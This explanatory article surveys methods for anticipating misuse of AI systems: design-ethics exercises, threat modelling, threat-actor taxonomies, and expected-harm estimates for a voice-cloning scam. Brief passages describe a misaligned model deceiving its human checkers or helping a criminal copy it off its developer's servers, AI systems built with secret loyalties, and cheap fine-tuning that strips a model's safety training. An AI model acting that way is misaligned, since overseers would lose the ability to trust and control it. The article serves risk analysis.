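# Anticipating misuse and perverse incentives of AI systems

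## The two questions: who would abuse the system, and what does it reward?

Anticipating misuse means working out, before a technology reaches its users, who might use it to do harm, and how. With AI systems, this goes together with studying what behaviour the system's design, its measures of success and its maker's business model will reward, including behaviour that nobody wanted. AI developers, security researchers and government institutes do this work to decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most of their methods are older than these systems and come from computer security and the social sciences.

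One exercise, "Think About the Terrible People", lets a design team cover both questions in a single meeting. It belongs to ethicist Shannon Vallor's *Ethical Toolkit*, a set of seven tools for engineers and designers that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University published in June 2018. Vallor wrote the Center's materials with Brian Green and Irina Raicu. Omidyar Network, the investment firm that paid for the materials, presented them in *Ethics in Tech* as a way for technology companies to make ethical troubleshooting part of product development. Vallor introduces the exercise with a 2017 remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about why engineers keep having to repair the internet: "it didn't occur to us that there were criminals".

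The team answers four questions at key stages of design:

- Who will want to abuse, steal, misinterpret, hack, destroy or weaponise the product?
- Who will use it with alarming stupidity or irrationality?
- What rewards, incentives or openings has the design inadvertently created for those people?
- How can the team remove them?

In Vallor's worked example, designers at a baby monitor company propose a tiny radio tag for a child's shirt collar. It would show parents, babysitters and daycare workers where the child is, and a hard press would send an alert to the adult's phone. The designers imagine it helping a carer who is bathing an elderly parent while the children play upstairs. When they consider how it could be abused, they find three ways. Neglectful carers could leave young children at home alone, on the excuse that the app will tell them if a child calls for help or wanders off. Because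 the tag keeps transmitting outside the home, networks of child predators could use the signal to locate unattended children in the neighbourhood. And anyone could slip the tag into the collar of a teenager, a spouse, an employee or an enemy. The designers shelve the product until they can find a way to restrict it to appropriate uses.

The company is invented, so the case shows how the exercise should run, but it isn't evidence that real teams would find as much or would give up a product over it. The abuse it describes is still typical, in that nobody has to break the device. The carer who goes out relies on the alert as the designers built it, the predator reads a signal that the tag already emits, and the jealous spouse needs only access to a shirt.

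### Misuse, theft, weaponisation and perverse incentives

Misuse occurs when a person or organisation uses an AI system to cause harm, whether or not the system works as designed. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot is misusing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-documented cases. It also notes that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

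Some developers define misuse more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines it as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm *against the intent of the developer*. This fits the fraudster well enough, but it fits badly when the company that runs the system profits from the harm, or when a government commissions a surveillance tool and uses it exactly as intended. Leaving out those cases would exclude much of what people fear from AI.

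Theft is taking a system, or a working copy of it, without the owner's consent, as when an intruder copies a model from its developer's servers. It harms the public only if the thief, or someone the thief supplies, misuses the copy. Weaponisation is misuse that turns a system into a means of attack. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The boundary between weaponisation and other misuse is unclear, but its exact position matters little.

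A perverse incentive is a reward that encourages behaviour contrary to the purpose of whoever set it up. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes hearings in Broward County, Florida, on whether elderly or disabled people were competent to manage their own affairs. The court wanted an impartial examination, yet it paid a psychiatrist $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. This suggests that the fees influenced the verdicts but does not prove it, since most people who reach such a hearing may well be incapacitated, and Kerr gives no figures from a county with flat fees for comparison.

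### Carelessness, and models that act against their users

The carer who trusts the collar and goes out for the evening means the child no harm, so this is strictly careless use, not misuse. Vallor's second question is meant to catch it. A team has reason to look for both at once because they often involve the same feature, but the remedies differ. A warning or a sensible default may be enough for a careless user, but a warning won't stop a determined abuser.

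A model that itself acts against the people it serves is a separate problem. Shah and colleagues classify risks by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident wrong answers that pass human checking, even though it has the information to know they are wrong. If a system causes harm unknowingly, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance, there is no adversary, and they call it a mistake. They note that these categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off its developer's machines.

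Progress on misalignment does not automatically reduce misuse, and it may increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a highly capable system that faithfully does what people want can also help people who want to do something terrible. It argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques that do not are possible in principle. The argument concerns future systems with general intelligence, so nobody can yet check it against events. Even for present systems, though, it is hard to dispute that obedience is desirable only if the user can be trusted.

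### Where the methods come from

Computer security has the longest history of asking who would abuse a system. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) asked "Secure from whom?" and complained that vendors advertised "hacker proof" software without specifying the attacker. He pointed out that organised criminals will spend money and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students will rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, so a defence that stops the students may be useless against the criminals. Threat modelling, the discipline that grew up around such questions, produces a structured account of who might attack or misuse a system, by what steps, and with what result. Schneier contributed the attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it.

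Software designers also came to ask who would abuse a system, but they started from "use cases", short descriptions of what a system should do for someone. In 2000, two Norwegian researchers, Sindre and Opdahl, inverted the form to create the "misuse case". *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines this as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or for someone with a stake in it, and calls the person who starts it a "mis-actor". RIT's lecture slides, *Misuse Cases*, pair the use case of a driver driving a car with the misuse case of a thief stealing it.

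Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to write the ordinary use cases first, since misuse depends on there being something to use, and then to look for misuse cases that include ordinary ones. They expect this to be common because attackers can often accomplish much through a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, a crook floods the system through the registration form that customers use. When they published the template, they had tried it only on small examples and said it still needed testing in industry.

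Social scientists study rewards that backfire, and three of the best-known statements of the problem date from the mid-1970s. Kerr's article, first published in 1975, describes an insurance company that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of government programmes, proposed that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the activity it measures. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. His remark became the most quoted of the three, though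 in a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line.

Kerr gives four reasons why such schemes persist. Managers like simple, countable standards, overvalue work that is easy to see, and sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency. Kerr suspects that they are also sometimes hypocrites who are getting the behaviour they want while claiming to want another. This possibility is worth considering whenever a company describes the harmful effects of a profitable product as unintended.

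A mismatch between reward and stated goal is sometimes justified. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewards that seem inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so. An analyst who finds that a system rewards something other than its official purpose therefore has reason to ask its owners why, and may have found a fault.

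### Why one question leads to the other

On its own, the security tradition tends to take attackers' motives as given and concentrate on what they can do. The literature on incentives is mostly about ordinary people, such as claims clerks, psychiatrists and teachers. Vallor's third question, what the *design* offers to the people on the list, joins the two. Carers who were already neglectful will use the collar, but it may also tempt some who would otherwise have stayed at home to go out, because expecting a text message if something goes wrong makes neglect seem less risky.

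Safeguards can do the same. Kerr mentions an American programme that pays whistleblowers up to thirty per cent of the value of the fraud they report, with no upper limit. An employee who discovers a fraud early then has a reason to let it grow, or even to take part, before reporting it. Kerr infers this from the programme's rules and cites no actual case. A list of likely criminals would miss this kind of risk, because the employee may have been honest before the reward was offered.

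Changing the rewards can also be a defence. In an example from Schneier's article, a burglar without special equipment can open a safe most cheaply by paying a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. A thicker door wouldn't prevent this, but paying the employee more might. If that raised the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would cost $60,000, which Schneier supposes would go to thugs who threaten the employee. The figures are made up for illustration, but they show that changing the rewards can make an attack more expensive and may also push the abuser towards a nastier one.

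Incentives inside the developer also matter, because they determine whether anyone hears the answers to these questions. Another of Vallor's invented companies makes online games, and one of its games fails badly after encouraging antisocial behaviour among players. A later review finds that staff had foreseen each ethical risk. Team leaders had set up rewards to promote "cohesion", but these rewarded careless design and discouraged people from raising worries.

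Removing a reward will not stop everyone who would abuse a system. Schneier's terrorists are willing to die for their goal, and Vallor expects some people to abuse a product for no rational purpose, so a developer has to block their access instead. Some developers also regard the wider incentives as beyond their control. Shah and colleagues recognise "structural risks", which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and attribute them to incentives and culture. They leave these risks out of their plan because, they argue, addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. That is a fair description of the limits on a single company's powers, though a company does choose its own metrics and prices.

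### Who holds the model

A developer's ability to block abusers, or to withdraw a reward after release, depends on who holds the model. A trained AI model consists essentially of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and give customers access through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The developer can then monitor traffic, refuse requests, suspend accounts and change the model quickly. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses these controls over the downloaded copies. It also loses them over any copy stolen from a closed model.

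Altering a downloaded model can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so restricting access to an API does not guarantee that a model's protections will hold. However, the developer can shut down such a service, whereas it has no way to recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

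Open release also has advantages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that it spreads power more widely and makes safety research possible, and warns that keeping some models' weights closed might concentrate a great deal of power. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if their abilities grew.

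In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI based the comparison on 70 narrow tasks and does not offer it as a forecast. But if the gap holds, a developer that keeps a dangerous cyber capability behind an API has about half a year before an abuser can download something comparable.

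## Who might misuse a system, and how teams identify them

A team can work out who is likely to abuse a system in four steps:

1. List everyone who can reach the system, directly or through someone else.
2. Ask what each of them could gain by misusing it.
3. Write a profile of each plausible abuser, or "threat actor", covering aims, skills and resources.
4. Look for people whom the list has left out.

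The list of people who might misuse a system depends on how it will be used. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that use largely determines the risks of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that customers adapt to many tasks. They ask who interacts with the model, who uses its output, and what the output goes into. One of their examples is a tool that analyses videos of job interviews. The list for this tool would include recruiters, applicants, the technicians who store the videos, and the vendor that supplies the model. If the employer sends the analyses outside the company, the list would also include the recipients.

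These people often stand to gain something other than money. A recruiter who already has a favourite may want a score that justifies the choice. A technician may be curious about an acquaintance's interview, and the vendor may want the recordings to train its next product. None of them needs much skill, because they all already have access.

### Abuser and survivor archetypes

Product designers often write the profile as an archetype, a short sketch built around a goal. The Process for Inclusive Safety, created in 2018 and described in the web design magazine A List Apart, pairs an abuser archetype with one or more survivor archetypes. The abuser sees the product as a tool for harming a stranger or someone they know, and the survivor is the person they harm.

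The team begins by reading about how people have abused similar products. Where it can, it interviews survivors and those who help them, such as hotline workers and lawyers, and offers to pay survivors for their time. The author advises against interviewing self-declared abusers, so the team learns about them second-hand.

A team may need to imagine several survivors of abuse for one product. One doesn't know that anyone is tracking her. Another knows that a stalker keeps finding her but can't work out how, and a third understands what is happening but has been locked out of the devices in her own home. With these people in mind, the team spends at least four hours looking for new forms of abuse. One suggested way to start is to spend half an hour inventing plots for *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, before turning to more realistic harms.

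Testers then use the archetypes as test scripts. For a fitness app, a tester plays a man trying to find out where his ex-girlfriend lives, although her profile is private. The tester looks for her running routes and searches her followers' accounts. If any of this reveals where she is, the app enables stalking. For a smart thermostat, a tester plays the survivor and tries to find out who keeps changing the temperature and how to remove that person's access. A team that profiled only the abuser might not think to run the second test.

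Archetypes contain little about a person's ability. This omission hardly matters when the abuse only requires tapping through an app, but it matters a great deal when a model might help someone build a weapon, because the developer then needs to know what that person could already do alone.

### Six attributes of a threat actor

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing such people by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The taxonomy covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model after release. The last two columns of the table show how Zhang classifies two invented actors.

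| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: skill with AI models | Writes prompts in existing apps | Achieves what the field thought impossible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Domain knowledge: expertise in the harmful field, without AI | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
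| Infrastructure: equipment and access already in hand | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time horizon, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researcher is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, and has pursued the plan for months with almost no money. The criminal group has five members and an informal leader. It has money and some skill with AI, but it knows little about its targets and wants to be paid within days.

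Zhang argues that the researcher and the criminals call for different tests, though both might loosely be called "moderately capable". The researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the developer should test whether the model helps a trained person plan and organise the work. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so the developer should test whether the model speeds up research on those targets and lowers the expertise they need.

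Zhang bases the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The time tiers are less reliable. For physical attacks, Zhang uses 272 American terrorism cases with usable records of planning time. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that planning and undetected access are different phases of an operation, so "a month" may not mean the same thing for both kinds of attack.

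Coding an actor is also harder than the table suggests. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer AI apps, which matches the first tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second. The criminals have "intermediate" fluency, the name of the second tier, but Zhang assigns them the third. Zhang also puts them in the third tier for infrastructure, which is reserved for equipment that an actor controls outright, although they rent theirs. Zhang reports no test of whether separate analysts would code the same person alike, and these inconsistencies suggest that they might not. Choosing which profiles to test is also a problem, since the tiers allow 12,500 combinations and a developer can test only a few.

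Zhang deliberately left motive out of the taxonomy because its purpose was to classify capacities. A team that fills in all six rows still has to ask what the actor wants.

Even so, the taxonomy is more precise than what most AI companies publish. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026, looking for descriptions of the people who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. Magic, which develops coding models, gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either field. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such descriptions.

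The vagueness matters because developers estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the system than without it. Two companies may both report low uplift even though one assumed a novice and the other a trained chemist. Zhang counted only what the policies state. Some companies may keep fuller profiles private, but outsiders can't check those.

### RAND's scale of attackers

The research organisation RAND took a simpler approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which asks how strong a developer's security must be to prevent theft. It sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the scale in a study of how to protect the research ideas behind AI models. They give these definitions:

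| Level | Comparable to the work of | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
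| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels classify operations, so a skilled group's attack on low-priority targets counts as OC2. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. A developer can therefore state a goal in a few words, such as security against OC3, and outsiders can judge whether the goal is high enough.

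Some people don't fit these simple levels. Zhang's lone researcher has an OC1 budget and an OC3 timetable. An insider may have little money and no hacking skill, but already has access. RAND puts insiders at OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. The level therefore indicates how much to invest in defence, but a developer still has to know which kind of OC3 attacker it faces before choosing defences.

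### People whom the lists leave out

People who already have a relationship with the victim or the system are easier to forget than terrorists, hackers and foreign states, partly because they look weak when judged by skill and money.

Intimate partners are the clearest case. In *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships* (2020), Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier point out that the people closest to us know the answers to our security questions, can access our devices and may have the power to coerce us. A jealous husband could rank in Zhang's lowest tier for skill, organisation and money and still read every message on his wife's phone, because many ordinary defences are designed for remote attackers.

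Employees also start with inside access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many forms of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. For a later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who rated weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level to exploit, including OC1. Some of the employees involved mean no harm but say too much at a conference or over a drink.

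Paying customers can misuse a system while running what looks like a normal business. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse that it found and stopped among users of its Claude models, describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites took different political sides, and Anthropic concludes that the side depended on who was paying. A marketer in Kenya used the same template to advertise shops and to write political posts that posed as grassroots opinion. A Chinese studio advertised its dating apps as fully human, but more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people on them in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

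Developers' policies mention governments mostly as attackers, but a government can also be the client of the person using the system. Anthropic found a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, building a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A team that sorted its users by occupation would have classified this person as a software engineer.

Developers find it hardest to list themselves as potential misusers. Google DeepMind's researchers use a narrow definition of misuse that excludes the developer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could be a grave omission. People who seize power have historically needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about systems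 built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in by their makers, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Heads of state and senior staff at AI companies are best placed to seize power in these ways.

No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace most of the people a coup would need. But it does reveal a gap that a team can close with little effort by adding a profile of the developer itself. A leading developer would score near the top on almost all of Zhang's attributes, and unlike a thief, it can change how the model is trained. Outsiders probably have to write this profile, since few employees will volunteer to describe their chief executive as a threat actor.

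### Can skill still identify an attacker?

Zhang's taxonomy and RAND's scale both assume that an attacker's skill and resources are evidence of what they can do. Investigators have long reasoned in the other direction, from the attack to the attacker. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, they took sophisticated operations as a sign of state involvement and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals.

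Anthropic concludes that this no longer works. Its September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models. Those involved include suspected state spies, criminals, propagandists, working scientists, and rival AI companies. Almost all the misuse involved models below the company's most capable classes.

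The strongest evidence comes from the cyber cases. A lone hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Their methods resembled those of a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university were among the people behind a separate espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations. In each case, AI agents did work that would previously have needed a team. This undercuts one of Zhang's assumptions, that a person working alone cannot run parallel lines of work, no matter how skilled they are.

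However, Anthropic warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They also come from one company and include only people it caught, so the report would leave out a beginner who tried to hack a ministry and gave up, or an expert who escaped notice. The cases prove that some individuals can now run campaigns of this kind, but not how many can, or whether an average criminal could.

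Some of the report's details also fit poorly with its headline. One of the two students had interned at a security company. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software already had relevant expertise and hardware, and its test launch still appears to have failed. Anthropic's own analysts still treat sophistication as a clue. They judged that a writer of Chinese intelligence briefings was using "state-grade tradecraft", partly because the research was so sophisticated. In the biology section, they observe that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated.

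Skill-based profiles survive, I think it is fair to say of the evidence, in a reduced role.

Investigators infer who the attacker is from the attack, and the cyber cases make that inference much less reliable. A developer preparing a release starts with a person and asks what that person could do with the model. The developer still has to know what the person could do without it, because the aim is to estimate how much the model adds. If a beginner and an expert end up equally dangerous, the beginner has gained far more from the model.

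A developer can no longer dismiss someone for lack of skill, staff or money. The hacktivist ran the campaign on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the computing. A more useful profile would rate each actor twice, once without the system and once with it. RAND's scale can accommodate this change because RAND says that each level's definition overrides its title. One person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals over several months belongs at OC3, even though that level's title refers to syndicates and insiders.

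Anthropic suggests that intent now separates state groups from other attackers better than sophistication does. But intent is much harder to observe, as the company's biological cases show. These involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant any harm. It concedes that an automated filter cannot reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical work that could serve medicine or weapons. In one case, the request was a grant application for research on a virus, and Anthropic's staff had to look beyond it. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

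## Tracing and measuring the path from access to harm

Once a team knows who might misuse a system, it has to work out what that person would need to do to cause harm, and how much harm would follow. Security engineers have established methods for tracing these steps. Measuring the harm is newer, at least for AI, and the estimates are still rough.

A hypothetical company runs a service that copies voices. A customer uploads a short recording, types some text and downloads audio that sounds like the speaker reading it. Audiobook producers and people losing their speech to illness might use the service. A scammer could use it to phone a man's parents in his voice and ask for money.

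### The four questions of threat modelling

Threat modellers commonly work through four questions, which the security consultant Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, recommends as a common language for a whole business. The voice-cloning company could answer them like this:

1. *What are we working on?* The team describes each stage from the upload to the finished audio, including who can open an account and where the company stores recordings.
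2. *What can go wrong?* An intruder could steal the recordings. A customer could upload a stranger's voice and use the copy to deceive the stranger's family.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* The company could encrypt the recordings, demand proof that the speaker has agreed, or decide not to launch.
4. *Did we do a good job?* After the launch, the team compares complaints and police reports with the abuses it expected.

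The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changes the last question to whether the job was "good enough". This is more realistic because no team will think of every abuse. It defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to find concerns about security and privacy. A team that follows this definition literally might never consider the man's parents, who have no account with the company and do not appear in a diagram of its service.

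In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises companies to start with the worst plausible outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and look for the steps at which AI would help an attacker most.

### What STRIDE, attack trees and ATT&CK can miss

STRIDE is a checklist for the second question. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that the system's owner never granted). An analyst considers whether each of the six could happen in each part of a system. For the voice-cloning service, this should reveal that an intruder could read stored recordings or take over a customer's account.

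The analysis may not reveal the scam, because the swindler logs in with a genuine account, pays the bill and receives the promised audio. The scam is a form of spoofing, but the swindler deceives the parents, not the service. An analyst will see this if the diagram extends to the parents' telephone, but probably won't if it stops at the company's servers.

An attack tree avoids this problem because the analyst starts from the abuser's goal. Some of the steps below that goal are alternatives, and the abuser must complete others together. A step can involve either breaking into the system or using it normally. However, the analyst has to think of the goal first, and a detailed tree soon requires more information than anyone has.

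Staged models, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, describe an attack as a progression. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, is a more detailed staged model. It distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's objectives, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 14 tactics, running from reconnaissance, through getting into a network and moving between its machines, to the final damage. Real attackers may skip some tactics, repeat others or change the order.

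ATT&CK helps an analyst find the stage at which an AI model would save an intruder the most effort. It is less useful for the voice scam, which doesn't require entering a network. Even for intrusions, a developer can't use it to decide which requests to refuse, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same program, and the model will help both.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* proposes starting with what the company wants to protect, which should include users' safety and trust as well as its data, and then identifying actions the system should never take. It also recommends that threat models cover accidental misuse, such as a user treating a confident wrong answer as expert judgement. For the voice-cloning company, a useful rule would be that the service never copies a voice without the speaker's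 consent. The swindler breaks that rule even though the software is working properly.

### An attack tree for the voice-cloning scam

The swindler's goal is to get money by posing as someone the victim trusts. To succeed, the swindler needs all of the following:

- **A convincing voice.** This requires a recording of the person *and* a means of imitation. The means could be this company's service, *or* a competitor's, *or* a model downloaded from the internet, *or* a talented mimic.
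- **Contact with the victim.**
- **A story** that persuades the victim to pay without checking.
- **A payment** that goes through before anyone stops it.

As an invented example, suppose that a swindler who tries this company's service gets a usable voice 80% of the time, and that all other sources together provide one 50% of the time. If the swindler can try both and the chances are independent, the combined chance is 0.8 + 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 90%. If the company completely blocks swindlers from using its service, the chance drops to 50%, and successful scams fall by 44%. If the other sources also worked 80% of the time, the same block would lower the chance from 96% to 80%, and successful scams would fall by only 17%.

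Blocking payments helps most, because every route to the money requires one. If families called back on a number they already had, or banks delayed unusual transfers, and this stopped half the payments, half as many scams would succeed, whichever tool the scammers used.

The voice-cloning company doesn't control payments, so its best opportunity to prevent harm comes when a customer tries to create the voice. It can then ask for evidence that the speaker agrees. If it refuses to create the voice, it prevents everything the customer might have done with the copy. Filtering the text afterwards would be less effective, since a message from a son who has lost his wallet looks the same whether or not the son wrote it. Checking consent can also block legitimate customers, because someone who has already lost their voice may be unable to record a new statement of agreement.

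### From a path to an amount

A tree shows how harm could happen, but a company deciding whether to launch also needs some idea of how much to expect. A simple formula gives the average loss per year:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success**

The table applies it to the voice scam. All the inputs are invented.

| | With existing tools | With the new service |
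|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Loss per success | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Successful scams per year | 500 | 3,000 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$2 million** | **$12 million** |

None of the inputs more than doubles, yet the harm grows sixfold, because the increases multiply.

The average swindler takes $10,000 a year with existing tools and $40,000 with the new service, a fourfold uplift. Marginal risk is the harm the system adds, here $10 million a year. The original 200 swindlers account for $6 million of the increase, and the 100 newcomers for the rest.

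Marginal risk depends on what a launch is compared with. If swindlers could already do $9 million of damage with a competitor's voice-cloning service, this company's launch would add only $3 million. That might justify launching, but every company in the market could truthfully call its own contribution small and make the same argument.

Microsoft objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact and likelihood. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide, so calling it "unlikely" is falsely reassuring. Microsoft would rank risks by severity alone and use likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

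The formula partly addresses this objection because it includes the number of attempts. A 1% chance of success sounds low, but over 300,000 phone calls it would mean about 3,000 successes. But an average can hide the risk of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $12 million a year could come from 3,000 families losing $4,000 each, or from a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing $12 billion. A company might reasonably accept one and refuse the other, so it needs to know the range of possible losses as well as the average.

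### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for making such estimates with real data and expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, which the companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues applies to cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, discarded unrealistic combinations, and settled on nine. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
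2. Build a model of each scenario from the four factors in the formula, and split the chance of success into ATT&CK tactics.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the yearly losses if attackers had no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The study uses two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.
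5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of yearly losses.

The researchers considered building an attack tree of a typical company network but rejected the idea because one network can't represent all the others, data on specific networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Instead, they assumed that an attack succeeds only if the attacker succeeds at every tactic in the scenario. They calculated the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for the separate tactics, each estimated on the assumption that the previous tactic had worked.

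Multiplying the stages' success rates makes the result sensitive to small changes in them. If an attack has five stages and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. If each stage works 90% of the time, the whole attack works 59% of the time. An error of the same size in the experts' estimates for each stage would distort the result just as much.

For the fifth step, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, compare their reasoning and estimate again. They considered one scenario, in which an organised criminal group (OC3 on RAND's scale) holds a small company's data to ransom. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed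 their answers in an online workshop and revised them. This one scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess at a quantity has no upper limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

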